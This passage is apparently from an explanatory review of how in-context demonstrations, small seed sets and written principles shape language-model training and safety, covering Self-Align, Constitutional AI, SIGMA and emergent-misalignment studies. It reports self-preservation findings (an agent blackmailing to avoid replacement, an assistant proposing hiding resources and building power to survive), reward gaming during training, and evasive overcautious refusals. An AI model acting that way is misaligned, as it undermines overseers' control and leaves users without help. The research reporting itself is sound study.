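average error of single orders = error of the prediction averaged over orders + cost of using a single order

With the results of 256 simulated coin tosses in the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B fell short of the ideal prediction by only 0.02 bits per toss. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, averaging the model's predictions over 16 orderings of eight demonstrations raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could easily be chance.

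Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a model that represents each token's position in the text. When they gave every demonstration the same position numbers, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21, and predictions became slightly worse. In a task where only the first demonstration was relevant, the same change made performance much worse. Sensitivity to order is therefore useful in general because order affects the meaning of most text, even if it doesn't matter in some lists of demonstrations.

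The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a model can be close to Bayesian on average across different orderings of the examples and still depart from Bayesian behaviour in a particular prompt. A developer's prompt has only one order, so the average is of limited help in predicting how the model will handle a borderline request.

### Copying and compressed tasks

Bayes' rule describes what the output should be, but not how a model computes it. Researchers have found two mechanisms that might perform this computation, both in attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. If "Hello!" has come after "Answer:" three times, it becomes more probable after the next "Answer:". A function-vector head produces a vector that represents the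 task in compressed form. Adding this vector to the model's internal state can make the model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful demonstrations.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models and tested the models on language tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling the function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and more so in larger models. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided the researchers left the strongest function-vector heads intact. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

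These models had at most seven billion parameters, and the tasks called for much shorter answers than an assistant gives. Induction heads mattered more on a different measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token of a document with how well it predicts the 50th. Copying may therefore do more to spread stock phrases through long answers than to determine what the task is.

The explanations lead to different expectations about demonstrations, and each has trouble with some of the evidence on assistants or on order.

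| Explanation | What should matter most | What should matter little | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian evidence | How well an example separates one kind of writer from others | Order | Rearranging examples can change the output |
| Copying | Words and layouts that recur | Meaning | Models refuse harmful requests after harmless examples |
| Compressed task | What all the examples have in common | The wording of any one example | Restoring one sentence of refusal made smaller models safer |

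More than one of these explanations can be true. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences of rolls from a fixed collection of loaded dice. The models learned to represent each die with its own vector. Partway through a sequence, a model's internal state was close to a mixture of these vectors, weighted approximately by the Bayesian probability of each die. A model may therefore use compressed task representations to approximate Bayes' rule. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a trained assistant on the personality questions that Bigelow and colleagues had used.

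The small models could often predict rolls from dice outside the collection too, using a nearly separate part of their internal state that summarised the rolls so far. They could do this only if their training had included enough different dice, which may be why Xie and colleagues' models, trained on only five processes, failed on unfamiliar ones. A real base model's training is far more varied, so demonstrations might do more than select behaviour it already has.

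The pattern did not hold when Yan and colleagues hid a long string of nested brackets among random tokens, because no short summary of the sequence was enough to predict what came next. Conversations with an assistant can also depend on details from much earlier, so findings from dice may not apply to them.

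## What happens when a small seed set generates the training data?

If a developer uses a few pages of handwritten text to generate a model's training data, those pages can influence every conversation the model has. Self-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues tried on GPT-3 in 2022, was an early method of this kind. Later methods for training safe assistants have reused both its procedure and its seed tasks.

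### From 175 tasks to 52,445

Self-Instruct starts with a pool of 175 handwritten tasks, each made up of an instruction and one worked example. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Software draws eight instructions at random from the pool, six of them handwritten and two generated earlier, and lists them in a prompt.
2. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
3. With 31 labelled seed instructions in its prompt, GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task or not.
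4. GPT-3 writes an input and an output for each new instruction, using worked examples from the seeds as demonstrations.
5. Software discards new instructions that closely resemble one in the pool, and some that a text model can't carry out, such as those that mention pictures.
6. The remaining instructions join the pool.

For classification tasks, GPT-3 had to write the output before the input, because it tended to favour one label when it wrote the input first. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote a grammatically correct sentence.

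The cycle produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed, with 82,439 worked examples. The seeds remained influential as the pool grew because six of the eight instructions in each prompt were always handwritten. By the end, a given handwritten instruction was about 900 times as likely to appear in a prompt as a given generated one.

The test for resemblance in step 5 compares wording, using a score called ROUGE-L. Its usual form is

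ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

where m and n are the lengths of the two instructions in words, and LCS is the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Wang and colleagues kept a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against everything in the pool. Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea". The table shows what would happen to three invented instructions.

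| New instruction | Words in common | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about the mountains | 6 | 0.86 | Discarded |
| Write a poem comparing the sea to a parent | 5 | 0.63 | Kept |
| Compose some verses on the ocean | 1 | 0.15 | Kept |

The last instruction asks for much the same thing as the one in the pool, but it easily passes the filter. The filter therefore ensures varied wording, which is only a rough guide to whether the tasks are varied.

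Many of the generated examples were wrong, but training on them still improved GPT-3. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but 58% of the outputs were correct. On 119 standard language tasks, GPT-3's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 after training, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. On 252 new requests of the kind users might make, the trained model gave acceptable answers only 5% less often than that InstructGPT model.

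Fine-tuning on the 175 seed tasks alone gave worse results on these requests. Adding generated data improved quality, but the improvement almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Keeping the generated requests but having a better model, DaVinci003, rewrite the outputs improved the results by another 10%. By then, the quality of the answers limited the model more than the number of tasks did.

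### Following one demonstration into the weights

Self-Align, which Sun and colleagues published in 2023, adds rules about what to refuse, which Self-Instruct lacks. It turned the base model LLaMA-65B into an assistant called Dromedary in four stages. One demonstration, which asks who is president of the US in 2025, shows how handwritten text passes through these stages.

In the first stage, Sun and colleagues generated requests from the 175 tasks in Self-Instruct and 20 new prompts for kinds of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those that require legal expertise or knowledge of future events. LLaMA suggested topics for each kind and then wrote questions about them. This produced about 367,000 requests, some of which presumably resembled the question about 2025.

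In the second stage, LLaMA answers each request with 16 principles and five demonstrations in its prompt. In the demonstration about 2025, the assistant says that its knowledge ends in September 2021 and that it can't predict who will be president, then offers some related facts. With this in the prompt, LLaMA is likely to answer a question about a future World Cup in much the same way and with the same date. The method doesn't check the date against LLaMA's training data. After filtering out poor answers, the researchers had 258,878 left, or more than 50,000 for each demonstration.

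The third stage is fine-tuning. Write G for the principles, D for the demonstrations, x for a request and y for an answer. LLaMA drew its answers from p₀(y | G, D, x), but the training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

This formula omits G and D, and the researchers also deleted the "internal thoughts". If thousands of answers about recent or future events mention September 2021, training makes the model more likely to mention that date when asked any such question, even without a demonstration in the prompt. Sun and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than LLaMA with the full prompt.

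The demonstration's phrasing may have spread further than its date. Its answer about 2025 states what the model can't do, then continues, "However, I can give you the following information". When asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, Dromedary says it is unable to give instructions and continues, "However, I can offer the following information". It begins the same way when asked "Can you trust Asians?", then lists opinion polls about Asian Americans. A formula for admitting ignorance of the future can also make a reasonable refusal, but it leads Dromedary to treat the prejudiced question as one that lacks data. These are only a few sample answers, and other demonstrations may contain similar phrases, so the resemblance doesn't prove where the formula came from.

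### Short answers and another prompt

After the third stage, Dromedary's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question. In the fourth stage, Sun and colleagues wrote another prompt that encouraged longer answers, used it to generate 358,777 answers from the fine-tuned model, and trained LLaMA on them.

The length of the handwritten text was one likely cause of the short answers. The principles and demonstrations took up about 1,800 of the roughly 2,000 tokens that LLaMA could handle at once, so the researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens. The demonstrations may also have been too brief, since models tend to copy the length of the answers in their prompts.

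The table shows results on two tests, in percent. The first uses the items that Askell and colleagues wrote, in which a model chooses between two ready-made answers. In the second, TruthfulQA, the model writes its own answers to questions that test whether it makes false claims. Alpaca, included for comparison, is LLaMA-65B fine-tuned on answers from DaVinci003.

| Test | LLaMA | Alpaca | Dromedary, third stage | Dromedary, final |
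|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer chosen, harmlessness | 71 | 76 | 91 | 91 |
| Better answer chosen, helpfulness | 83 | 85 | 86 | 85 |
| Better answer chosen, honesty | 72 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Better answer chosen, all items | 77 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Truthful | 57 | 47 | 74 | 72 |
| Truthful and informative | 53 | 47 | 57 | 61 |

Harmlessness improved greatly, and the final model came close to ChatGPT's 95%. Truthfulness also improved, partly because the model became more cautious. After the third stage, 17% of Dromedary's answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with 4% of LLaMA's, as one would expect from a model that has learned to acknowledge gaps in its knowledge. The longer answers reduced that share to 11% but slightly lowered scores on the multiple-choice items, an effect Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". When GPT-4 judged answers to open-ended questions, Dromedary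 beat DaVinci003 and Alpaca but lost to ChatGPT.

The researchers' count of fewer than 300 handwritten lines leaves out the prompt for longer answers, the two sample conversations they gave Dromedary in the GPT-4 comparison, and 910 training examples about the assistant's identity that they adapted from another project. The total is still tiny, but the researchers kept adding text when the first results disappointed them.

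### A successor with six demonstrations

Sun and colleagues later rewrote the demonstrations so that each answer moved from a general statement to specifics and back. The new assistant, Dromedary-2, did better, even without the separate stage for longer answers. But the researchers also switched to Llama-2-70B, a newer base model that could handle twice as much text, so the improvement could have come from either the new demonstrations or the new model.

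*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the rest of Dromedary-2's training, which used six demonstrations and 31 principles. The fine-tuned model compared pairs of its own answers according to one principle at a time. A reward model learned from these comparisons to score answers by whichever principles appeared in its prompt, and reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to earn high scores. Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, against 6.9 for the version of Llama-2-70B that its developer had trained with 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million human preferences.

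During early runs, the assistant learned to score well without answering better. It gave vague advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers, and added lessons nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote a principle against each habit and found these principles very effective. People therefore supplied new rules as well as the starting text, and the quality of those rules depended on how well they could spot bad habits.

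### The handwritten part of Constitutional AI

Self-Align puts its principles in the prompt before the model answers, whereas Constitutional AI, from Bai and colleagues, applies its principles afterwards. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. Given a handwritten instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, the model writes that hacking is an invasion of privacy. It is then told to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against hacking the wifi. The model revised each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

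The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added handwritten samples of both to the prompt. For the next stage, in which a model judged pairs of answers, they wrote 16 more principles and supplied sample judgements.

The seed set was a small part of the human input to Constitutional AI. Training also used 42,496 human-written attempts to provoke harmful answers, 135,296 human-written requests for help, and the same number of human comparisons of how helpful the answers were. The method replaced only the human labels for harmlessness.

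The details of the handwritten text seem to have mattered little for the revisions. Harmlessness scores hardly changed with the number of principles. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revised answers still improved, and large models did almost as well without the critique step. Wording may have mattered more in reinforcement learning. After too much of this training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

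### Why a few bits might deserve close study

Bai and colleagues argued that when training relies on so few bits of information, those bits deserve careful study, and Sun and colleagues make the same point about Self-Align. Anyone can read its 16 sentences, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of preference labels and describe their combined effect. A mistake in one of the sentences, such as an unchecked date, is therefore easy to find, but it affects a great many training examples if nobody catches it.

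But a short text can have complicated effects. The word "ethical" in a principle contains very little information, and the model supplies the rest from what it learned in pre-training. Someone could study all 16 principles and still not know how the model would handle a novelist's question about poisons. Bai and colleagues' finding about the number of principles also suggests this, because if most of them can be removed without lowering the score, the model must already connect each one with a broad idea of harmlessness. The text is still worth studying closely, but the study has to include what a particular model does with it.

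### A constitution with one principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic later tested how short a constitution could be. They reduced it to roughly "do what's best for humanity", worded in nine ways. One version asks which answer would appeal to someone who "deeply loves humanity". The researchers chose the wordings somewhat arbitrarily and didn't try to improve them.

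Researchers wanted to discourage an assistant from expressing a desire for power, survival, self-replication, risk or an identity of its own. A small assistant wrote two answers to each of many questions about these traits, and a base model with 175 billion parameters used a principle to pick the better one. The researchers then trained preference models, which score answers, on these choices.

Two of the preference models were trained on the same questions and pairs of answers, and differed only in the principles used to choose between the answers. One used four specific principles for each trait, and the other used the general principle. The model trained with the general principle did nearly as well on some traits, but on self-identity it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that self-identity is less connected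 to the good of humanity, so the model had no clear basis for choosing. The general principle also worked well only for preference models with 175 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

The researchers then trained assistants with reinforcement learning. One was trained with a single principle and human judgements of helpfulness. It was almost as harmless as an assistant trained with the original constitution, and much less inclined to express a desire for power. When the researchers asked both how they would protect something essential to their survival that others might take, the assistant with the original constitution suggested hiding it and building up its own power. The one-principle assistant said it would not do anything deceptive or harmful merely to survive. Another one-principle assistant, trained without the helpfulness judgements, became evasive as training went on.

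The general principle also made the assistants stop expressing opinions on almost anything, an effect that none of its nine wordings mentions. When asked whether it would say that its country should welcome immigrants, the more helpful assistant replied that AI systems shouldn't express views on such issues. The models interpreted the principle as calling for silence, though it isn't obvious that silence is best for humanity. Kundu and colleagues regard this dependence on the model's interpretation as a potentially huge problem, because the interpretation comes from the pre-training data and probably varies with language and era.

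The human input also went beyond "one principle". The researchers wrote sample judgements and 44 questions, from which a model generated 97,706 more questions. The better assistant learned from another 97,706 human comparisons.

### Generating training from a specification

*SIGMA*, a method published in October 2026 by researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, uses a model specification instead of handwritten demonstrations. The specification is a document that describes how a model should behave and why. The researchers adapted its three chapters, on safety, ethics and helpfulness, partly from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The other handwritten inputs are prompts and short lists of subject areas and threats, such as a user with bad intentions.

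Qwen3.6-27B, an existing assistant, used these to generate 935 seed scenarios. It turned the scenarios into pairs of tasks that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether somebody had authorised an action, and wrote a marking scheme for each task. It then checked that the tasks were consistent with the specification and hard enough to be useful, and revised those that failed. This produced 14,274 tasks. With the specification in its prompt, the model wrote 16 answers to each task and marked them itself, and was then trained on the best.

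The researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B as an email agent that learns it is about to be replaced. It took an unethical action such as blackmail in 79.1% of trials before this training and 3.8% afterwards. The training tasks were single questions, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of situation. But the model had already been through its developer's full training, so this is not evidence that a specification alone can turn a base model into an assistant.

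### Seeds, base model or filters?

Researchers could measure how much the handwritten demonstrations matter by rewriting them, generating new data, retraining the same base model, and comparing its refusals before and after the change. None of the experiments on Self-Instruct, Self-Align or Constitutional AI does this. Sun and colleagues left even testing the removal of individual principles to future work. The available evidence comes from experiments that changed other parts of the process.

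Alpaca and Dromedary both started from LLaMA-65B and trained on requests generated by versions of Self-Instruct. Alpaca's answers came from DaVinci003, while Dromedary's came from LLaMA with principles and demonstrations in its prompt. When asked how to break into someone's online accounts, Dromedary declines but Alpaca explains how, even though DaVinci003 also declines. Alpaca probably didn't pick up DaVinci003's refusals because its training requests gave DaVinci003 few occasions to refuse. Self-Align, the method used to train Dromedary, had 20 extra prompts to produce difficult questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the requests from that of the demonstrations.

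The requests also affect which principles a model is trained to apply, since a principle that no request calls for can't have much effect on the weights. In Self-Align's data, ordinary requests mostly led LLaMA to cite the rules on reasoning, step-by-step answers and creativity. The difficult questions more often led it to cite the rules on reciting knowledge and giving balanced views.

*SIGMA* directly tested the effect of rewriting principles by retraining its model with five versions of the specification. A version with only the safety chapters reduced misbehaviour the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 before training to 66.8. A version with only the helpfulness chapter did little to stop harmful use of tools. Deleting the explanations but keeping the headings weakened the effect. It made little difference whether the text explained the values behind its principles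 or broke the principles down into rules. What the document covers therefore seems to matter more than how it is written, at least for a model that already understands such documents.

Checking and revising the generated tasks also affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers trained on first drafts instead, the rate of unethical actions rose from 9.0% to 20.3% in a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning. The whole increase came from the blackmail scenario, and harmful use of tools hardly changed. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since the rate varied without a clear pattern when the researchers made one, two, four and eight attempts at writing tasks from each seed scenario (9.8%, 1.1%, 3.3% and 3.8%, respectively).

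Kundu and colleagues found that their preference models, unexpectedly, did better with answers written by a 6.4-billion-parameter assistant than with those from a 175-billion-parameter one, possibly because the smaller model's answers were more varied. In Self-Instruct, better answers to the same requests improved the results by 10%.

These experiments use different models and measures, so their results can't show how the three influences rank. They do suggest that the handwritten text and the requests determine which kinds of conduct the training covers, that the model determines what general words such as "ethical" mean in practice, and that the filters determine which of the model's attempts become training data. The evidence is weakest on the effect of the demonstrations' wording, where there is little beyond Dromedary's echoes and the confounded improvement in Dromedary-2.

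### What large developers use now

Large developers moved away from tiny sets of demonstrations early. By 2022 Anthropic no longer began training with context distillation from the fourteen conversations because, as Bai and colleagues explain, reinforcement learning improved the models much more. Companies now train on so much other data that a handful of demonstrations is unlikely to determine much of a commercial assistant's behaviour.

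Written principles have become more important. Sun and colleagues counted at least 58 rules for Claude in 2023, and in January 2026 Anthropic published the much fuller constitution that the SIGMA researchers adapted. Developers have also found more ways to train on written principles. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model reasons about a safety specification in its prompt and then trains on that reasoning with the specification removed, much as Self-Align did with its principles. Other researchers, including some at Anthropic, have trained models on documents that explain the reasons behind a specification.

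These documents are still small compared with the data they help produce. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) envision systems in which people only start the process, and the model then generates, selects and learns from its own data. The starting text would then be nearly all that people contributed directly, so the few-bits argument would apply more strongly than it did to Self-Align.

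OpenAI's latest changes leave more to the model's interpretation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company says it has reorganised its specification around five values, including honesty and care, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover, and it is looking for ways to teach them the reasons for its principles. The SIGMA results give some support to explaining principles rather than just listing them. But Kundu and colleagues' assistants, which took "do what's best for humanity" as a reason to have no opinions, show how a model can draw a lesson nobody wrote down from a general value.

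## How far does training on a few examples spread beyond their subject?

Dromedary seems to have picked up a phrase from one demonstration and used it on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning can also spread opinions and values beyond the subject of the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security flaws, and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training on bad medical advice, and harmful examples in a prompt also caused it in Gemini.

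Anyone checking a seed set would probably remove insecure code or bad medical advice. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tests training answers that a careful reader might well approve.

### From tax policy to criminal justice

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI assistant, on one small set of questions and answers at a time. Three sets answer the same 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, one leaning right, one leaning left and one balanced. On what to tax, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the economic cost of taxing capital and profits, while the left-leaning answer stresses the benefits of taxing concentrated wealth. Smaller sets of 50 to 150 answers cover musical taste, food safety, business, workplace policy and dietary supplements. Language models generated the answers, but a person could easily write a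 set of this size. The answers are factually defensible, except in one deliberately false set about food safety.

To see how far the influence of each set spread, the researchers asked the fine-tuned model about subjects that the set didn't cover, and another model scored how far each answer leaned to the left or right. The shift on a question p is

Δ_k(p) = s̄_k(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄_k(p, original model)

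where k is the dimension being scored, such as social values, and s̄_k is the average score over repeated answers. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift clearly differs from zero.

Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers about economics moved it to the right on most subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and medicine, and training it on left-leaning answers moved it to the left. The shifts were smaller on everyday matters such as holidays and food. Answers about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed, so the shift wasn't just a general effect of fine-tuning. The models' preferences about physical directions also changed, with those trained on right-leaning answers more often choosing to turn right or stir clockwise. This suggests that part of the effect is a shallow association between words.

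Ordinary professional material had almost as much influence as answers about economics. Fifty answers about workplace policy, which tended to explain individual problems in structural terms, moved GPT-4.1 about 90% as far to the left as the 200 left-leaning economics answers did. Sets of 62 business and finance answers had about three quarters of the effect of the economics sets.

Training on the balanced economics answers moved the model politically to the right of where it had started. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's original views. A writer who tries to be neutral can therefore still shift a model's politics, because the size and direction of the shift depend on the model's starting point as well as on the text.

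### Does prompting have the same effect?

Graham and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with a few-shot baseline to see how much of the shift came from training and how much GPT-4.1 would show after only reading some of the examples. For the baseline, they prompted the untuned model with five question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from the training set and told it to continue with the same style and values "across all topics". They averaged the results over five different draws. Amplification is the amount by which the fine-tuned model's shift exceeds the baseline's.

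The table gives some of the shifts for the economics sets. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Subject of the question | Right-leaning, fine-tuned | Right-leaning, prompted | Left-leaning, fine-tuned | Left-leaning, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
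| Health and medicine | −0.13 | 0.00 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

On economics, five examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects, the left-leaning prompt had more effect than the right-leaning one. Averaged over all ten ideological subjects, both fine-tuned models shifted by about 0.2, while the left-leaning prompt produced a shift of 0.15 and the right-leaning prompt almost none. Some of the leftward shift may come from having examples of any kind in the prompt, since five pieces of snobbish music criticism also moved GPT-4.1 to the left on most subjects.

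Amplification doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the fine-tuned model saw all 200 examples four times and the prompted model saw five of them once. A prompt with all 200 might have spread the opinions further. The comparison is still useful to a developer, who can easily try five examples in a prompt before training. From that trial, a developer would have correctly expected the left-leaning set to affect views on criminal justice, but would have missed the same effect from the right-leaning set.

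### Extreme answers and the role of tone

The average shifts were modest, but some individual answers shifted much more. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing ones, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Many of these prompts invite an extreme answer, for instance by stating a bigoted claim as if everyone agreed with it. The researchers therefore also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each, and counted the extreme answers.

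| Training answers | Right-wing extremity | Left-wing extremity | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Economics, right-leaning, assistant tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Music, country fan | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Music, hip-hop fan | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |
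| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% |
| Food safety, accurate | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Food safety, false | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% |

Ideology alone doesn't explain the first two columns of scores. The model trained on right-leaning economics was slightly more extreme on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones, and training on balanced answers raised right-wing extremity as much as training on right-leaning answers did. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken an assistant's safety training, which would make a model more likely to go along with a leading prompt. The open questions are better evidence of whether a model has adopted a point of view, and the balanced model gave no extreme answers to them.

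Only the 28% and 51% measure the effect of innocuous data, because the 69% comes from the model trained on falsehoods. Both figures are rough. With only eight questions, the 95% interval for the right-leaning economics model runs from 7% to 48%. A model also judged which answers were extreme, although the researchers checked the ones it flagged and largely agreed. Some of the answers they print as extreme, such as the claim that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages, are part of ordinary political debate. Others, such as a genetic explanation of racial differences in test scores, go well beyond it.

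When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style, keeping the questions and content the same, extreme answers to the open questions fell from 28% to 2%. The shifts on other subjects were smaller too. This may be because a page of academic polemic suggests a particular kind of professor, while an answer in the assistant's normal voice is weak evidence of a new character. But the same kind of rewriting raised extreme answers from 7% to 12% when the original training answers were in the voice of a classical-music snob.

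A change of tone in the training examples can also make a model less safe. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, with frequent references to purity and contamination. They then scored how firmly models objected to dangerous delusions, such as a user's plan to stop taking insulin. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, the model trained on plain accurate answers scored 0.82, and the model trained on the wellness version scored 0.58. The last model also used the wellness voice when answering questions about hobbies, so it seems to have learned a general manner that made it gentler with people who needed correcting.

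The political shifts also appeared when the models chose between fixed answers, with no judge involved, and in an existing survey of political opinions. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed within a percentage point of the original model's, except in the model trained on falsehoods. In Gemma-3 12B, an open model, the shifts went in the same directions but were smaller. Adding an equal number of neutral examples about programming and everyday tasks roughly halved the left-leaning shift and left a clear rightward shift on only two of ten subjects.

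### One refusal that restores many

If a few examples can damage a model's conduct far from their subject, a few might also repair it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned trained assistants on 100 harmful answers, after which the models complied with nearly every harmful request. They then fine-tuned the models again, for ten passes, on a single example that paired the request "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

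| Model | Originally | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data had also done some damage. Training GPT-4.1 to write database queries raised its failure rate from 0% to 12.4%. Training it on ten safety examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, brought the rate back to 0%. The repair hardly affected the models' skill at the tasks they had been fine-tuned for, and it also worked on models damaged with 1,000 harmful examples.

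The result depended on the choice of example. An algorithm had picked the refusal from 256 candidates to restore the model's original behaviour on harmful requests without changing its behaviour on its new task. Zhang and colleagues also tried other examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was failing 95.2% of the time. Three general refusals reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 0.3%, while examples about particular kinds of harm reduced it to between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware).

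Wording may explain some of this. The researchers' printed examples of general refusals include "Sorry, I can't help you". Their example from the other group warns that cracking a wifi password may be illegal and recommends legitimate networks, but contains no refusal. GPT-4's sympathetic advice about revenge in Huang and colleagues' prompts also lacked a refusal.

To explain how one example can do so much, Zhang and colleagues studied its gradient, the set of changes to the weights that would most quickly make the refusal more probable. They split the gradient for each weight matrix into independent directions, each with a strength σ, and calculated the share of the total that the strongest k directions account for:

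share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_r²)

where r is the number of directions. The strongest 20 accounted for between 86% and 95% in four models, out of the thousands that a matrix of this size allows. In mathematical terms, the gradient is approximately low-rank. Changing the weights along just 20 directions was enough to restore safety.

A text of a few dozen tokens can only push each matrix in a few dozen independent directions, so a concentrated gradient is expected. It is more telling that different refusals push in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the directions for a single general refusal overlapped with those for the whole collection by 0.75 to 0.94, so one refusal can substitute for many.

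All these models had been through safety training before the researchers damaged them, so the example may have restored an old ability rather than created a new one. The results support this, because each model returned to roughly its own starting level, and Mistral, originally the least safe, was still the least safe after the repair. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for the three models to end up in the same order as before. This also fits Arora and colleagues' finding that light fine-tuning mostly changes how likely a behaviour is and leaves the knowledge behind it intact.

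Zhang and colleagues didn't try their example on a base model. The closest comparison is LIMA, which started from a base model and still helped with some malicious requests after training on thirteen refusals. The tests differ, but they suggest that a single refusal has a much larger effect on a model that has already learned to refuse than on a base model.

### One problem for reinforcement learning

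Reinforcement learning offers a clearer test of whether one example can teach something new. In 2025 Wang and colleagues (not the researchers behind Self-Instruct) reported that reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem could match training on a full dataset. A model attempts the problem many times, software marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the experiment with two models on both mathematics and logic puzzles.

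They first measured how good each model already was at each task, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model gets c of n sample attempts right, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that succeeds once in 16 attempts, for example, has a pass@8 of 50%. Measured this way, Qwen2.5-7B was strong at mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B was weak at it. Both were weak at most of the logic puzzles but strong at a set called Operation, which asks them to apply newly defined mathematical symbols.

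| Model and task | Before training | One chosen example | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics (strong) | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama, mathematics (weak) | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, Operation (strong) | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama, Operation (strong) | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen, varied logic puzzles (weak) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, varied logic puzzles (weak) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

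One example brought large gains where the model was already strong and none where it was weak. The full dataset helped in every case, so the weak models could learn the tasks but needed more than one example. A randomly chosen mathematics problem also raised Qwen's score, to 58.7.

Prior ability is a better explanation for results like Qwen's than memorised test questions. Some researchers suspect that the test questions were in the model's pre-training data, and Qwen could complete many of the mathematics questions from their opening words. But neither model could do this for Operation, where one example still helped.

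Wu and colleagues also found that a model trained on one logic puzzle that it could sometimes solve got better at puzzles of the same type but not at other types. If the model never solved the puzzle, every attempt got the same mark, so it had nothing to learn from. The results on refusals follow a similar pattern, although being good at mathematics is different from being safe. In both cases, one example has wide effects only where earlier training has prepared the model for them.

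### The same answers with different instructions

The wording around a training answer can change what a model learns from it. In *Research note on window shifting training*, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 500 answers of a chosen length. They kept the answers the same but varied an instruction at the start of each request to ask for a shorter or longer reply.

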